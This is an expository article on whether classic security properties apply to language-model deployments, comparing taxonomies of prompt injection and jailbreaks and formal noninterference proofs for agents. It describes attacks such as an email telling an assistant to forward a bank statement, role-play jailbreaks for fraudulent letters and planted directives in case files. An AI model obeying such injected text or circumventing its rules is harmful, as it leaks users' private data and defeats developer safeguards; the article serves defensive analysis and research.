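# Whether confidentiality, availability and access control apply to the inputs and outputs of AI models

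## Security properties and the parts of a language model deployment

Computer security aims to keep information and computing services available only to the people entitled to them. Since the 1970s, practitioners have described a secure system in terms of confidentiality, integrity, availability, and control over who may do what. These properties do not depend on what the system is for, so a payroll database and an airline's booking system both need them. They are harder to apply to a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text to generate text in response to its input, because its input and output are free text and people use it for almost anything. Researchers and vendors disagree on whether the properties apply to that text unchanged, apply only to the software around the model, or must be replaced by a new notion of security.

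### The four properties

The founding texts come from the era of time-sharing, when many users first shared one machine. In *Protection*, Lampson (1971) wrote that the original motive for protection was to keep one user's malice or error from harming others. He listed three harms: destroying or modifying another user's data, reading or copying it without permission, and degrading another user's service, for example by using up the disk. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) sorted violations into the same three groups, which they called unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use. Their examples of denial of use include crashing the system and firing a bullet into the computer.

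The modern names describe the absence of these harms. Confidentiality means information reaches only those authorised to have it. Integrity means information and the system's behaviour change only in authorised ways. Availability means authorised users can get the service when they need it. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2011) uses similar wording, describing availability, for example, as "timely and reliable access to and use of information".

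The first three properties are outcomes, while access control is the mechanism that determines which party may perform which operation on which resource. All four depend on what "authorised" means. Saltzer and Schroeder define an act as unauthorised if it runs contrary to the desire of the person who controls the information. An act can be called a breach only if that person has such a desire and has expressed it.

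### The access matrix and the reference monitor

Lampson also supplied the standard way of recording who may do what, the access matrix. It has a row for each party and a column for each resource, and each cell contains the operations that party may perform on that resource. Party d may perform operation a on resource x if and only if a is in the cell A[d, x], so an empty cell means no access. Real systems rarely store the whole matrix, since most of it is empty. Some store it by column, so that each resource has a list of the parties who may use it (an access control list). Others store it by row, so that each party holds a set of unforgeable tickets (capabilities).

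The entries change over time, which makes it harder to determine who could gain access to a resource. Lampson allowed a resource's owner to add entries to the resource's column. Saltzer and Schroeder asked whether someone named O'Hara could in any way access file X. Answering this requires checking O'Hara's cell, then whether O'Hara may alter that cell, then whether O'Hara may alter the rules on who may alter it, and so on.

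A table of authorised accesses needs a mechanism to enforce it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, set out the concept of a reference monitor, a trusted component that checks every access by any program to any resource against such a table. Anderson required the checking mechanism to be tamper-proof, to run on every access, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Honeywell's operating system GCOS III did not meet these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended this check while the operating system worked on the user's behalf. The operating system had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to examine completely.

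Any such check also depends on knowing who is asking. Lampson illustrated this with an idealised system in which programs communicate only by messages. If program 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9. The system adds the first number itself, and the sender cannot change it. The recipient can therefore rely on the sender's identity without relying on the rest of the message.

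### Why engineers call security non-functional

Software engineers distinguish what a system must do from the qualities it must have while doing it, which they call non-functional requirements. SEBoK's *Non-Functional Requirements (glossary)* (2025), an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, lists security and availability among the typical ones. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), the international standard for software quality, has nine quality characteristics and similarly separates security from functional suitability, meaning that the product's functions meet its users' needs. A payroll program can calculate overtime wrongly and still be secure, or calculate every salary correctly but show them all to the whole company.

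The boundary between functional and non-functional requirements is less firm than these lists suggest. In *On Non-Functional Requirements* (2007), Glinz compared about a dozen definitions of the term and found no consensus. For example, the security requirement "The system shall prevent any unauthorized access to the customer data" is non-functional under all of them. It stays non-functional if the engineer requires that an unauthorised person's probability of success be below 10⁻⁵. But if the engineer writes that the database shall grant access only to users who have identified themselves by user name and password, the requirement describes a function. Glinz proposed classifying a requirement by the concern that prompted it, so the password rule remains a security requirement however it is phrased. The place of availability is also unsettled. A draft ISO/IEC standard on measuring software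 quality (2026) groups it with fault tolerance and recoverability, and puts confidentiality in a different group.

For practical purposes, the distinction works if three things already exist. The first is a specification of the function, so that an engineer can tell a wrong result from a security failure. The second is a set of identified parties and resources, which form the rows and columns of the access matrix. The third is a security policy that states what is allowed, so that people can judge what counts as a breach. Even then, preventing all unauthorised use is what Saltzer and Schroeder called a negative kind of requirement, which is hard to prove because designers have to show that they have anticipated every possible threat.

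### A payroll database

These preconditions matter in ordinary cases, such as a company that keeps its salaries in a database. Dana runs the payroll, Erik works in the warehouse and Farah is the auditor. The company lets all three see the average salary of each department.

| | Salary records | Department averages | Payment run | Access log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, payroll clerk | read, write | read | execute | – |
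| Erik, warehouse worker | – | read | – | – |
| Farah, auditor | read | read | – | read |

Suppose Erik reads the salary records. Farah can establish a breach of confidentiality by finding the read from his account in the access log and checking that his cell in the matrix is empty. She does not need to know what the salaries were or how Erik interpreted them. If someone other than Dana changes Erik's own salary from 38,000 to 48,000, that is a breach of integrity, and comparing the record with his contract will confirm it. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that an intruder can change information this way without seeing it.

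To define a breach of availability, the policy must also specify when authorised users need the service. If the payment run is due on the 25th and Dana, who is authorised to start it, cannot do so because somebody has filled the disk, that is a breach. The same outage at three in the morning on the 8th may harm nobody.

Access control can fail before any harm occurs. For example, a tester might sign in as Erik, who isn't allowed to see the salary records, ask for them and get them. Three parties, four resources and three operations make 36 combinations, so the tester can try them all and check that only the eight the matrix allows succeed.

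Even in such a small system, this method fails to prevent two kinds of disclosure. First, Erik is allowed to read the department averages, and the warehouse has only two employees. If the average salary there is 41,000 and Erik earns 38,000, he can work out that his colleague earns 44,000. The matrix forbids him to read that salary, yet the log contains only permitted requests. Saltzer and Schroeder knew of this problem, which arises whenever people may see statistics but not individual entries, but left it out of their tutorial as a matter for research. Second, Dana is allowed to read the director's salary and could tell a neighbour what it is. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991), a report on computer security in the United States, acknowledges that technical measures cannot stop people from doing what their jobs entitle them to do.

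### What a deployment consists of

People usually use a language model as part of a deployment, which combines the model with the software, data, accounts and tools that connect it to the world. According to the software company Red Hat, a model takes in bytes and returns bytes, and a vulnerability arises when the surrounding system uses the output bytes in a way that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability.

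A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token given the tokens so far, P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). *Practical LLM Security* (Harang, 2024), a talk by a security architect at NVIDIA, describes how these probabilities are turned into an answer. The software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, feeds the longer text back into the model and repeats this until it meets a stopping condition. The same question can therefore produce different answers, and unlikely answers eventually appear. If each answer independently has a one in 10,000 chance of being a particular unwanted one, the chance that it appears at least once in 10,000 answers is about 63 percent.

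A model's context is the text it receives when it answers, and several parties contribute to it. The application's developer writes the system prompt, a set of instructions at the start, and the user writes a message. In many deployments, the software also searches a collection of documents for passages related to the message and inserts them, which is called retrieval. The context includes the model's earlier replies and the results of any tools it uses, such as a web search or a calendar. These items appear separately on the screen, but *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the model as receiving them all as one continuous string.

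Developers divide this string with role tags, which label each stretch of text as coming from the system prompt, the user, a tool or the model itself. The tags are also supposed to carry authority. The system prompt takes precedence over the user, and the user takes precedence over the output of a tool, which the model should treat as information rather than instructions. The provider's software adds the tags, and if a user types one, the software can break it up into ordinary characters, so a genuine tag is as hard to forge as the number 6389 in Lampson's message system.

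The two cases differ in how the recipient works. Lampson's recipient was a program that compared the number with a list, but no line of code in a language model makes that comparison. The model has learned in training how text under each tag tends to affect what comes next, and the tag is one of many influences on the next token. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, asked whether training against misleading instructions teaches a model to tell the roles apart or only to recognise triggers it has met before. Ye and colleagues called role tags "a formatting trick that became the security architecture", a verdict that the security writer Schneier (2026) highlighted in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*.

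In a harmless demonstration, Harang instructed a model to translate a text into German. The text was a request to forget about translating and give the square root of 144. One answer was just 12, another was a faithful German translation of the request, and a third contained both the translation and the square root. The input doesn't determine which answer is correct, because it is a single string with nothing to mark where the instruction ends and the text to be translated begins.

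A model acts on the world through tool calls. It produces text in an agreed format that names a tool and the values to pass to it, such as the address and body of an email. Ordinary software reads this text and carries out the operation, using an account assigned to it. The result goes back into the context, and the process repeats until the model produces an output that ends the task. A deployment that works this way is called an agent. The software, not the model, holds the password and sends the email, so a conventional access check can be applied when the software carries out the operation. Harang advised designing everything downstream of the model as if an attacker had written its output, and he counted anyone who can get text into the context as a potential attacker.

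### Alice's assistant

Suppose Alice has an agent of this kind that can read her email and calendar and send messages from her address. She has a hospital appointment on Thursday at three. One morning she asks the agent to deal with her new mail, and the software fetches two messages. In the first, her colleague Bob asks to meet on Thursday afternoon. The second is from a stranger and contains a sentence telling any assistant that processes it to forward Alice's latest bank statement to an address given below. The developer's system prompt, Alice's request, her calendar and both messages are now in the same context.

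If the assistant forwards the bank statement, the stranger's message has worked as a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions from a party with no authority to give them. The message is untrusted content because its author has no authority over Alice's assistant. A jailbreak is a user's input that makes a model produce output its developer's rules forbid. For example, Alice might ask for a fraudulent letter in her bank's name, be refused, and then get it by presenting the request as a scene in a novel. Here Alice herself gets around the developer's rules, whereas the prompt injection made her the victim of someone outside the conversation.

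The programmer Simon Willison (2024) insisted on distinguishing prompt injection from jailbreaking because he kept seeing people use one term for the other. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, a page on the blog maxime.sh, quotes him. Willison defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt, and jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into the model. He took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. If a program pastes a user's text directly into a database command, and that text contains part of a command, the database executes it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by passing the command and the user's text to the database separately, but a language model receives both as a single string.

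Usage is not yet settled, which is part of a wider dispute over what counts as an attack on a language model. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* discusses the same confusion. Defining prompt injection by authority has the advantage of explaining why the same text can be an injection in one case and not in another. Harang's sentence about the square root is an injection if it was in a document the user wanted translated, but a proper instruction if the user typed it after changing their mind.

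### Bytes and meaning

At one level, Alice's mail and calendar are bytes that travel over networks, are kept in storage and are accessed through accounts. The security controls used for the payroll database work the same way here. The mail server can list the assistant's permissions, "read" for the mailbox and calendar and "send" for outgoing mail, and check every tool call against them. If Bob signs in with Alice's stolen password, the log will show a session that she did not start.

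The other level is the meaning of the text that goes into the model and comes out of it. The assistant can tell Bob that Alice is busy on Thursday afternoon, or that she will be at the hospital. The mail server handles both replies as the same operation, a permitted "send" from the same account to the same recipient, but only the second tells Bob about her health. A filter that blocks the word "hospital" would stop that reply but let through one saying that she is seeing her surgeon.

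Saltzer and Schroeder used the phrase "putting strings on information" for this kind of control, which continues after a program has legitimately received the information. For example, a client might give income figures to a tax adviser but not want them passed on to a firm that prepares mailing lists. Systems able to do this were rare in 1975, and their mechanisms were incomplete. One such system, ADEPT, gave every output file the highest classification of any data that went into it. In Alice's assistant, the same rule would mark the reply to Bob as medical information once the calendar had entered the context, even if the reply said only that she was busy. The rule is strict but defensible, because "busy" does depend on the appointment. Noninterference, the formal requirement that what an observer sees must not depend on the secrets, would forbid the reply for the same reason.

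Integrity, availability and access control can also hold for one part of the deployment and fail for another. The stranger's email reaches Alice unaltered and the system prompt is exactly as the developer wrote it, but the assistant's behaviour may still change in a way that neither Alice nor the developer authorised. The service may respond within a second and still not help Alice, because a sentence in her mail has led the model to refuse the task. When the assistant tries to forward the bank statement, the mail server allows it because the assistant has permission to send mail, but the server has no record of whose sentence led to the request.

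## Competing definitions of an attack on a language model

If Alice's assistant forwards her bank statement because of instructions in a stranger's email, almost everyone will call that an attack. Researchers disagree about whether the email attacks the model, the mail software or Alice. They disagree more about a case in which Alice gets the assistant to write a fraudulent letter in her bank's name by presenting it as a scene in a novel. She is an authorised user, the service works, and no secret leaves the system. The three positions on whether confidentiality, availability and access control apply lead to different conclusions about whether her request is an attack.

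### Sorting prompts by the three properties

*A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models* (Derner, Batistič and colleagues, 2024) applies confidentiality, integrity and availability to the interaction between a person and a model. In its taxonomy, confidentiality means that only the authorised recipient has access to the interaction. Integrity means that the interaction stays accurate, valid and complete, and availability means that authorised users can reach the model when they need it. The paper also sorts attacks by target, which can be the user, the model or a third party.

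The attacks on the user that Derner and colleagues describe resemble older attacks on networks. Someone between the user and the model can read, change or discard their messages, which breaches confidentiality, integrity or availability respectively. To imitate a changed prompt, the team added an instruction before a question to answer everything wrongly, and ChatGPT gave Lisbon as the capital of Spain. In another example, they added an instruction to mention the answer only briefly inside a long unrelated text, and ChatGPT named the author of *1984* near the end of a very long paragraph. They count this as an attack on availability because the user struggles to find the answer.

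The scheme is harder to apply when the attacker is the user. Derner and colleagues define prompt injection as making the model carry out tasks it was not intended for, and they classify it as an attack on the model's integrity. They classify using a model to write phishing emails or malware as an attack on a third party. Alice's letter could fit either category. They acknowledge that admitting only authorised users does not prevent such attacks, since registered users can launch them. They also acknowledge that telling harmless text from adversarial text is very hard: "one essentially needs an AI to judge an AI's input".

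*A CIA Triad-Based Taxonomy of Prompt Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) builds on their work but applies the properties to the model's output. It defines integrity as the trustworthiness and accuracy of that output, and it includes prompts that make a model produce nonsense among attacks on availability. Bad output can therefore count against either property, and jailbreaking appears among the case studies for both. The ratings are also hard to reconcile with the definitions. The paper rates a medical misdiagnosis by a model "severe" for confidentiality but only "moderate" for integrity, although a wrong diagnosis is an inaccurate output.

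*Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) collects exploits against products from OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and others to demonstrate that prompt injection undermines confidentiality, integrity and availability. The exploits are good evidence that the consequences of an injection fall under these traditional security categories, but they don't show whether the fault lies in the model or in the product built around it.

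### Only the system can be insecure

Red Hat places the fault in the product. It says a downloaded model usually consists of a definition and arrays of numbers, and that the input layer is the only point of contact. A crafted input could trigger a vulnerability there, but the company considers this unlikely if people build and load the model securely. As an example of insecure loading, it cites the first open models, which came as Python "pickle" files. These files can execute commands when loaded, so the sites that distribute models moved to a safer format.

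Red Hat does not treat prompt injection as a regular vulnerability, because it considers the problem intrinsic to language models and impossible to patch. Prompt injection can, however, trigger a vulnerability in the system. For example, if a system runs code that a model wrote to draw a diagram, the developers should assume that the code may be unsafe and run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. If they let it run unprotected, their system has a vulnerability. By the same reasoning, the stranger's email exposes a vulnerability in Alice's assistant, because the software sent a private document in response to unchecked text. The fraudulent letter does not expose a vulnerability as long as it only appears on Alice's screen.

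The argument about consequences is the stronger part of this position, because a model that writes "forward the bank statement" does no damage unless some software acts on that text. The argument about patching is weaker, because a flaw is still a flaw even if nobody knows how to repair it.

Later work adds a technical reason for looking at the system. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) examines the harness, the software that assembles the text a model receives. Some earlier attacks forged role tags and worked only if the model mistook them for real ones. In the newer attacks, the harness puts the attacker's text back into the context at a higher instruction level. The tag is genuine, so training the model to recognise forged tags would not help. The title of *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) expresses the same general position.

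### No policy, no failure

In *garak* (2024), a paper that introduces a tool for probing language models, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues call for a rethink of what "LLM security" means. They argue that attacks on language models are mostly linguistic, so defenders cannot rely on what they know about cryptography and internet protocols. They define the field as the study of how language models fail in use, what conditions lead to the failures and what can reduce them. The tool's documentation, *What is LLM security?*, defines the field more broadly, to include all of information security and natural language processing.

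Derczynski and colleagues limit this broad definition by tying failure to policy: "if no policy exists for the model, there is no failure mode". Getting offensive text out of a model that has no policy may be bad form, they write, but it is not a security issue. Suppose a bank and a publisher of crime novels deploy the same model. A prompt for a fraudulent letter might produce the same answer in both deployments, but that answer would break the bank's rules and be what the publisher wants. The team's automated attacker drew toxic replies from all seven models tested, at rates between 1.0 and 26.7 percent. By the same argument, these replies are security failures only if someone has decided that a particular deployment must not produce toxic text.

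This has a precedent in Saltzer and Schroeder, who made a breach depend on the wishes of the person who controls the information. What is new is that the policy governs meaning, so a person or a program has to read and judge each answer to enforce a rule such as "no fraudulent letters".

The argument has three difficulties. First, it is unclear whose policy counts. Derczynski and colleagues refer to the intentions of the application's builder, but the builder of Alice's assistant may never have thought about bank statements. Forwarding hers to a stranger is still a breach, because the statement is Alice's and she would not want it sent. Second, the argument implies that a developer could avoid all security failures by writing no rules. Derczynski and colleagues would presumably answer that probing comes first, since they want its results to help decision-makers write a policy. Third, if every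 unwanted output is a security matter, a clumsy translation is one too, which erases the line between a wrong result and a security failure.

### Misuse, integrity or something more

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify attacks by the attacker's goal in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For systems that make predictions, such as image classifiers, they keep the traditional security properties, so the goals are to disrupt availability, violate integrity or compromise privacy. They explain that researchers in this field tend to say "privacy" where people in traditional security would say "confidentiality". For systems that generate text or images, they add a fourth goal, misuse enablement, which means getting around technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use.

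A jailbreak belongs in this fourth category. Vassilev and colleagues do not need to say which uses are harmful, because the techniques for getting around a restriction are often the same whatever it forbids. Their definition requires a restriction, such as a system prompt or training that makes the model refuse, so it differs from the test in the garak paper. If a developer bans fraudulent letters in a written policy but does nothing to make the model refuse, a user who asks for one violates the policy without circumventing anything.

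The taxonomy's index lists injection through third-party content under availability, integrity and privacy, and injection by the user under the same three categories plus misuse. One technique can appear in several categories, depending on the attacker's goal. For example, a stranger might use injection to get Alice's bank statement, which compromises privacy, or only to stop her assistant from working, which is an attack on availability.

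In *LLM in the Middle*, a review that draws on 198 works about attacks and defences, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) use a similar classification but drop the fourth category and treat misuse as part of integrity. They concede in a footnote that a jailbreak may leave the model's file unchanged, whereas a changed file would be a strong sign of an integrity violation. They still count a jailbreak as a violation because it breaks the guardrails and makes the model behave differently from how its developers programmed it.

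With the merger, integrity covers 28 of the 52 threats in the review's tables, compared with 17 for confidentiality and 7 for availability. The tables list the same goal, "LLM Misuse", for all 28 integrity threats, so "integrity" and "misuse" have become nearly interchangeable. This loses a useful distinction that the NIST categories keep. When Alice gets a forbidden letter, the user has what she wanted and the developer's rule has failed, but when an outsider corrupts the assistant's work, the user is the victim.

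*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, June 2026) instead extends the list to eight objectives: confidentiality, integrity, availability, safety, privacy, fairness, accountability and agency control. Safety covers harmful instructions and attempts to bypass policy, so it includes much of what NIST classes as misuse. Agency control means that a model that takes actions must not exceed what the user intended, its tools permit or the organisation allows. The survey still cites the 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy.

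Adding objectives does not necessarily make the classification more precise. Natanzi and Tang match eleven families of attack to the objectives they most often affect. Integrity applies to eight of the eleven, and fairness to only one, the poisoning of training data. Agency control is more informative, because it describes what went wrong when the assistant sent a document that Alice had never asked it to send. The survey treats this as a case of the confused deputy, a privileged program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The survey recommends that a system record who authorised each action and which untrusted content influenced it.

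### The letter and the email in each scheme

Some of the schemes do not mention these exact cases, so the placements below follow from their definitions.

| Scheme | Alice's fraudulent letter | The stranger's email |
|---|---|---|
| Derner and colleagues | integrity of the model, or an attack on a third party | integrity of the model, then confidentiality |
| *A CIA Triad-Based Taxonomy of Prompt Attacks on Large Language Models* | integrity, possibly availability | integrity and confidentiality |
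| Red Hat | no vulnerability while the letter is only text | vulnerability in the system |
| Derczynski and colleagues | failure only if a policy forbids it | failure only if a policy forbids it |
| Vassilev and colleagues | misuse | privacy |
| Moia and colleagues | integrity | confidentiality, as the main damage |
| Natanzi and Tang | integrity and safety | six objectives, all but availability and fairness |

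For the email, the disagreement is largely about labels. Under every scheme, a private document reached someone who should not have had it, provided that Alice's wishes count as policy. An investigator could confirm the disclosure by finding the message in the log and comparing the recipient with the people allowed to see the statement, much as Farah confirmed the breach in the payroll database.

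The schemes differ substantively in how they classify the letter. Depending on which scheme a security team adopts, the letter is a breach of integrity, a misuse of an intact system, or not a security matter at all. Nobody can settle this from the log, which shows an authorised user sending a message and receiving a reply. The answer depends on whether "integrity" can apply to what a model writes.

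### Integrity without a reference value

Erik's salary in the payroll database can be checked against his contract, which shows what it should be. Likewise, if someone changes a model's reply on its way to the user, comparing the sent and received versions reveals the change. Derner and colleagues describe a loss of integrity as data changing between sender and recipient without their knowledge. Prompt injection, one of their own categories, does not fit this description, because the user receives exactly the text that the model produced.

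Image classifiers also have a reference value, the correct label. For example, an attacker may slightly alter a picture of a stop sign so that the classifier reports a speed limit, while a person still sees a stop sign. If f is the classifier, y is the correct label for picture x and δ is the small alteration, the attack succeeds when f(x + δ) ≠ y although y is still correct. In *Emerging Security Challenges of Large Language Models*, a working group report from a research seminar, Debar, Laskov and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers must reassess such definitions for language models. Unlike a slight change to a picture, a sentence instructing a model to ignore its task is noticeable to a human reader and changes the meaning of the text for people as well.

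Most requests to a language model, such as those for a summary or a condolence letter, have no single correct answer, and the model usually draws its answer at random from many possible ones. *A CIA Triad-Based Taxonomy* describes the model as a function that turns a prompt p into an output o = f(p), and an attack as a prompt whose output deviates from the intended behaviour. To measure that deviation, someone must first specify the intended behaviour.

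Answers to some questions can be judged against facts that don't depend on what the model's developer intended, such as which city is the capital of Spain. But if integrity means accuracy, every false answer is a breach, even when no attacker is involved. Debar and colleagues point out that such errors usually have no malicious cause and come from the way language models work. A definition that includes them measures quality, and a security team can't use it to determine whether anyone has interfered.

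Another possible reference is the answer the model would have given without the attacker's text. Suppose Alice's assistant would recommend hotel A in 60 out of 100 runs and hotel B in 40, and a hidden sentence on B's website raises B's share to 90. The shift is measurable, but no one can tell whether a particular recommendation of B was altered, because the assistant might have recommended B anyway. An honest review of hotel B would also change the recommendations, but Alice wants the assistant to take reviews into account. Comparing the two sets of answers does not distinguish this influence from the kind she objects to.

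NIST defines integrity in terms of a system's purpose. Integrity fails when an attacker makes the system "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce what the attacker wants. This definition works for an assistant with a narrow job, such as booking hotels within a budget, but gives less guidance for a model that people use for almost anything. Debar and colleagues observe that it is hard to expect a model to handle many tasks and still be free of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training and later sets off with a trigger. They suggest that a backdoor may be "just yet another task".

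Integrity is much easier to define for the parts of a deployment that have a stored or specified value. Natanzi and Tang's definition covers retrieved documents, tool arguments, logs and saved memories, as well as the correctness of the model's behaviour and outputs. An engineer can check whether a document has changed since its author saved it, or whether an email's recipient is the one Alice named, but has no such check for the tone or emphasis of a summary.

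### An attack as a conflict of instructions

One definition needs no reference answer because it depends on who gave each instruction. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compare language models with operating systems, which give some programs more rights than others. They argue that a language model treats every instruction as if it had the highest rights, so untrusted third parties can reach private data and functions. They propose ranking instructions so that the model follows the higher-ranked one when two conflict, and they train models to do this. Derczynski and colleagues credit them with the claim that attacks arise from a conflict between the application's builder, its user and the output of external tools.

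*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) likewise traces security vulnerabilities to conflicts between the provider, the user and third-party data. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the ranking to describe both of Alice's cases: a jailbreak is a user's instruction meant to override the system's instruction to be safe, and a prompt injection is a tool's response that overrides the user. This definition explains why the letter and the email seem related even though their victims differ.

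This definition is too broad, however. Suppose a bank's system prompt asks for a formal tone, and a customer asks the assistant to explain mortgages in the voice of a pirate. If the assistant complies, the user's lower-ranked instruction prevails over the developer's, so the request counts as an attack even though it harms nobody. If the bank deleted the line about tone, the same request would no longer count as an attack. The form of the request does not distinguish it from an attack either, because role-play is among the jailbreak techniques that Vassilev and colleagues list. The pirate request differs from Alice's novel scene in the purpose of the rule it breaks, which is to protect the bank's style rather than to protect people from fraud.

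An honest question can also lead to harm without any conflict. Alice might ask how many painkillers she may take after her operation and receive a dangerous answer. She wants a safe dose, the developer wants her to get one, and the context contains no text from anyone else. Under the conflict definition, this is not an attack, which seems right. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) uses a slightly different criterion. It counts injections and jailbreaks as failures of the hierarchy when they induce behaviour that conflicts with higher-priority instructions. If the system prompt requires safe medical advice, the dangerous answer conflicts with it even though the question did not. A test based only on behaviour would therefore group Alice's question with jailbreaks.

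Other sources use intent to classify this case. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures such as inaccuracy when no adversary is involved. Natanzi and Tang treat a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit or trigger by accident, but an attack as always intentional. Alice's assistant would then have a vulnerability that nobody attacked. This distinction is sensible, but it makes the definition harder to apply, because a nurse and a poisoner can type the same question about doses and the text does not show which of them intends harm.

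Web pages are the hardest case, since many consist of instructions to their readers. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to help prepare for Thursday's appointment, and it finds the hospital's page. There, the hospital tells patients to bring a list of their medicines, to eat nothing after midnight and to fill in an online form. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy* defines an instruction as the smallest unit of natural-language command that influences a model's behaviour, so all three are instructions. Alice wants reminders about the medicines and the fasting, and providing them creates no conflict. An assistant that ignored every instruction in third-party text would be useless here.

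The form is less clear. Filling it in would send details of Alice's health to the hospital, and she hasn't said whether she wants that. A rule that lets the assistant follow any instruction that doesn't contradict a higher one would allow it to fill in the form, but also to forward her bank statement. Alice asked the assistant to deal with her new mail and never told it to keep the statement private, so unless the developer wrote such a rule, nothing in the context explicitly contradicts the stranger's instruction. The instruction conflicts with what Alice would want, which the assistant has to infer. Defining an attack by conflict therefore requires a policy, as the garak paper's argument does, and much of that policy is unwritten.

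Even a written policy may not be enough to identify the attack. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested agents on legal work, where they must rely on case notes and internal memoranda. The agents treated a planted "partner directive" in a case file like a genuine one. When attackers could only plant text in the agent's environment, they succeeded in 18 percent of the finance tests, and their success rate in the legal tests was 3.6 times as high. The paper attributes the difference to the finance attacks relying on web pages, which the agents trusted less. A real directive from a partner and a planted one can have the same wording, so the agent would need a record of who wrote each one to know which to follow.

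Some attacks involve no conflicting instruction. In August 2026 Willison described an exploit involving a coding agent, and a reader objected that it was not a classic prompt injection because the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. He agreed and called it a "confused environment attack", in which the agent's environment produces the exploit. The precautions in his post include running the agent in a sandbox, restricting its network access and keeping passwords and keys out of its reach. They work the same way whether or not the attacker's text contains an instruction.

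## Proofs about agents that handle private data

A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do, whatever the model reads or outputs. Some researchers have extended this approach by proving mathematically that the software around a model protects private data even if the model follows an attacker's instructions. Such a proof does not depend on how often a particular model follows those instructions, but it requires an exact definition of a leak.

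### Noninterference

The strictest definition is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, describes each run r of an agent by three lists. Sec(r) contains the secrets the agent reads, Act(r) the attacker's actions, such as sending emails, and Obs(r) what the attacker observes, such as the replies. In this notation, an agent satisfies noninterference if the following holds for any two runs r₁ and r₂:

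Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) ⟹ Obs(r₁) = Obs(r₂)

Under this definition, an attacker who does the same thing in two runs must see the same thing in both, even if the secrets differ. It covers secrets that the agent reads while working. For secrets in a model's training data, researchers use other guarantees, such as differential privacy.

Suppose Bob emails Alice to ask for a meeting on Thursday at three, and her assistant answers for her. In one run she has a hospital appointment then, and the assistant replies that she is busy. In another she is free, and the assistant accepts. Bob sent the same email both times but got different replies, so the assistant violates noninterference. It could comply only by giving the same answer whatever the calendar contains, which would make it useless for arranging meetings.

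Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion for agents in general in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Once an agent has called a tool that may read secret data, enforcing noninterference would essentially bar it from calling any tool that may change something public.

### Declassification

Declassification permits some disclosure by adding a release policy. In the version that Dongol calls a disclosure bound, the policy is a function δ that reduces the secrets to the part the agent may reveal:

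Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and δ(Sec(r₁)) = δ(Sec(r₂)) ⟹ Obs(r₁) = Obs(r₂)

If δ gives the same value for all secrets, the disclosure bound is the same as noninterference. If δ returns the secrets unchanged, the agent may reveal everything. Alice could choose a δ that reduces each hour of her calendar to "busy" or "free". A hospital appointment and a haircut at three o'clock then have the same value, so Bob must get the same reply in both cases. The assistant may write that Alice is busy, but not that she is at the hospital or seeing her surgeon. The disclosure bound excludes both replies, unlike a word filter, because it compares runs instead of searching for words.

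The drawback is that somebody has to write a policy for each task. For example, Bob is allowed to know when Alice is busy, the hospital can also know why, and her accountant can see her bank statement but not her calendar. If Alice asks the assistant to deal with her new mail, she cannot list all the permissions in advance, because she does not yet know what the mail is about. Dongol also objects that a release policy describes what the agent may disclose, but not what a prompt injection adds to it.

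### An agent that never obeys strangers

Dongol replaces the written policy with a comparison to a reference agent, which does the same task as the real one but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is "relatively secure" if it leaks only what the reference agent also leaks. The task therefore determines what the agent may reveal.

The idea comes from research on processors. In speculative execution, a processor may save time by running instructions before the program's own tests have determined whether they should run. Attacks such as Spectre exploit this to obtain secrets. Dongol and others had earlier called a program relatively secure if speculation causes no leaks beyond those that occur when the processor runs the program in order. The new work replaces speculation with a model that may obey an injection.

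Dongol's proofs cover agents that plan before they execute. A trusted planner turns Alice's request into a fixed plan before the agent reads any untrusted content. The plan lists the tool calls and other steps, and the model does language tasks such as summarising an email. A runtime monitor, like Anderson's reference monitor, allows or denies every tool call and every read of untrusted content.

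The real agent and the reference agent run the same plan under the same monitor. They differ only in that the real agent's model may also issue tool calls prompted by the untrusted text. The attacker chooses two functions that describe this misbehaviour. The parser determines which texts the model treats as instructions and which tool call each one produces, and the oracle determines when the model follows them. The arguments of an injected call may depend on everything in the agent's memory, including the secrets.

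Two runs r₁ and r₂ leak a pair of secrets (σ₁, σ₂) if they meet these conditions:

Sec(r₁) = σ₁, Sec(r₂) = σ₂, Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂)

The agent is relatively secure if, whenever two of its runs leak σ₁ and σ₂ respectively, the reference agent also has two runs that leak σ₁ and σ₂ respectively. Each reference run must start with the same memory and trusted inputs as the run it matches. Both reference runs must contain the same attacker emails, but these may differ from the emails the real agent received.

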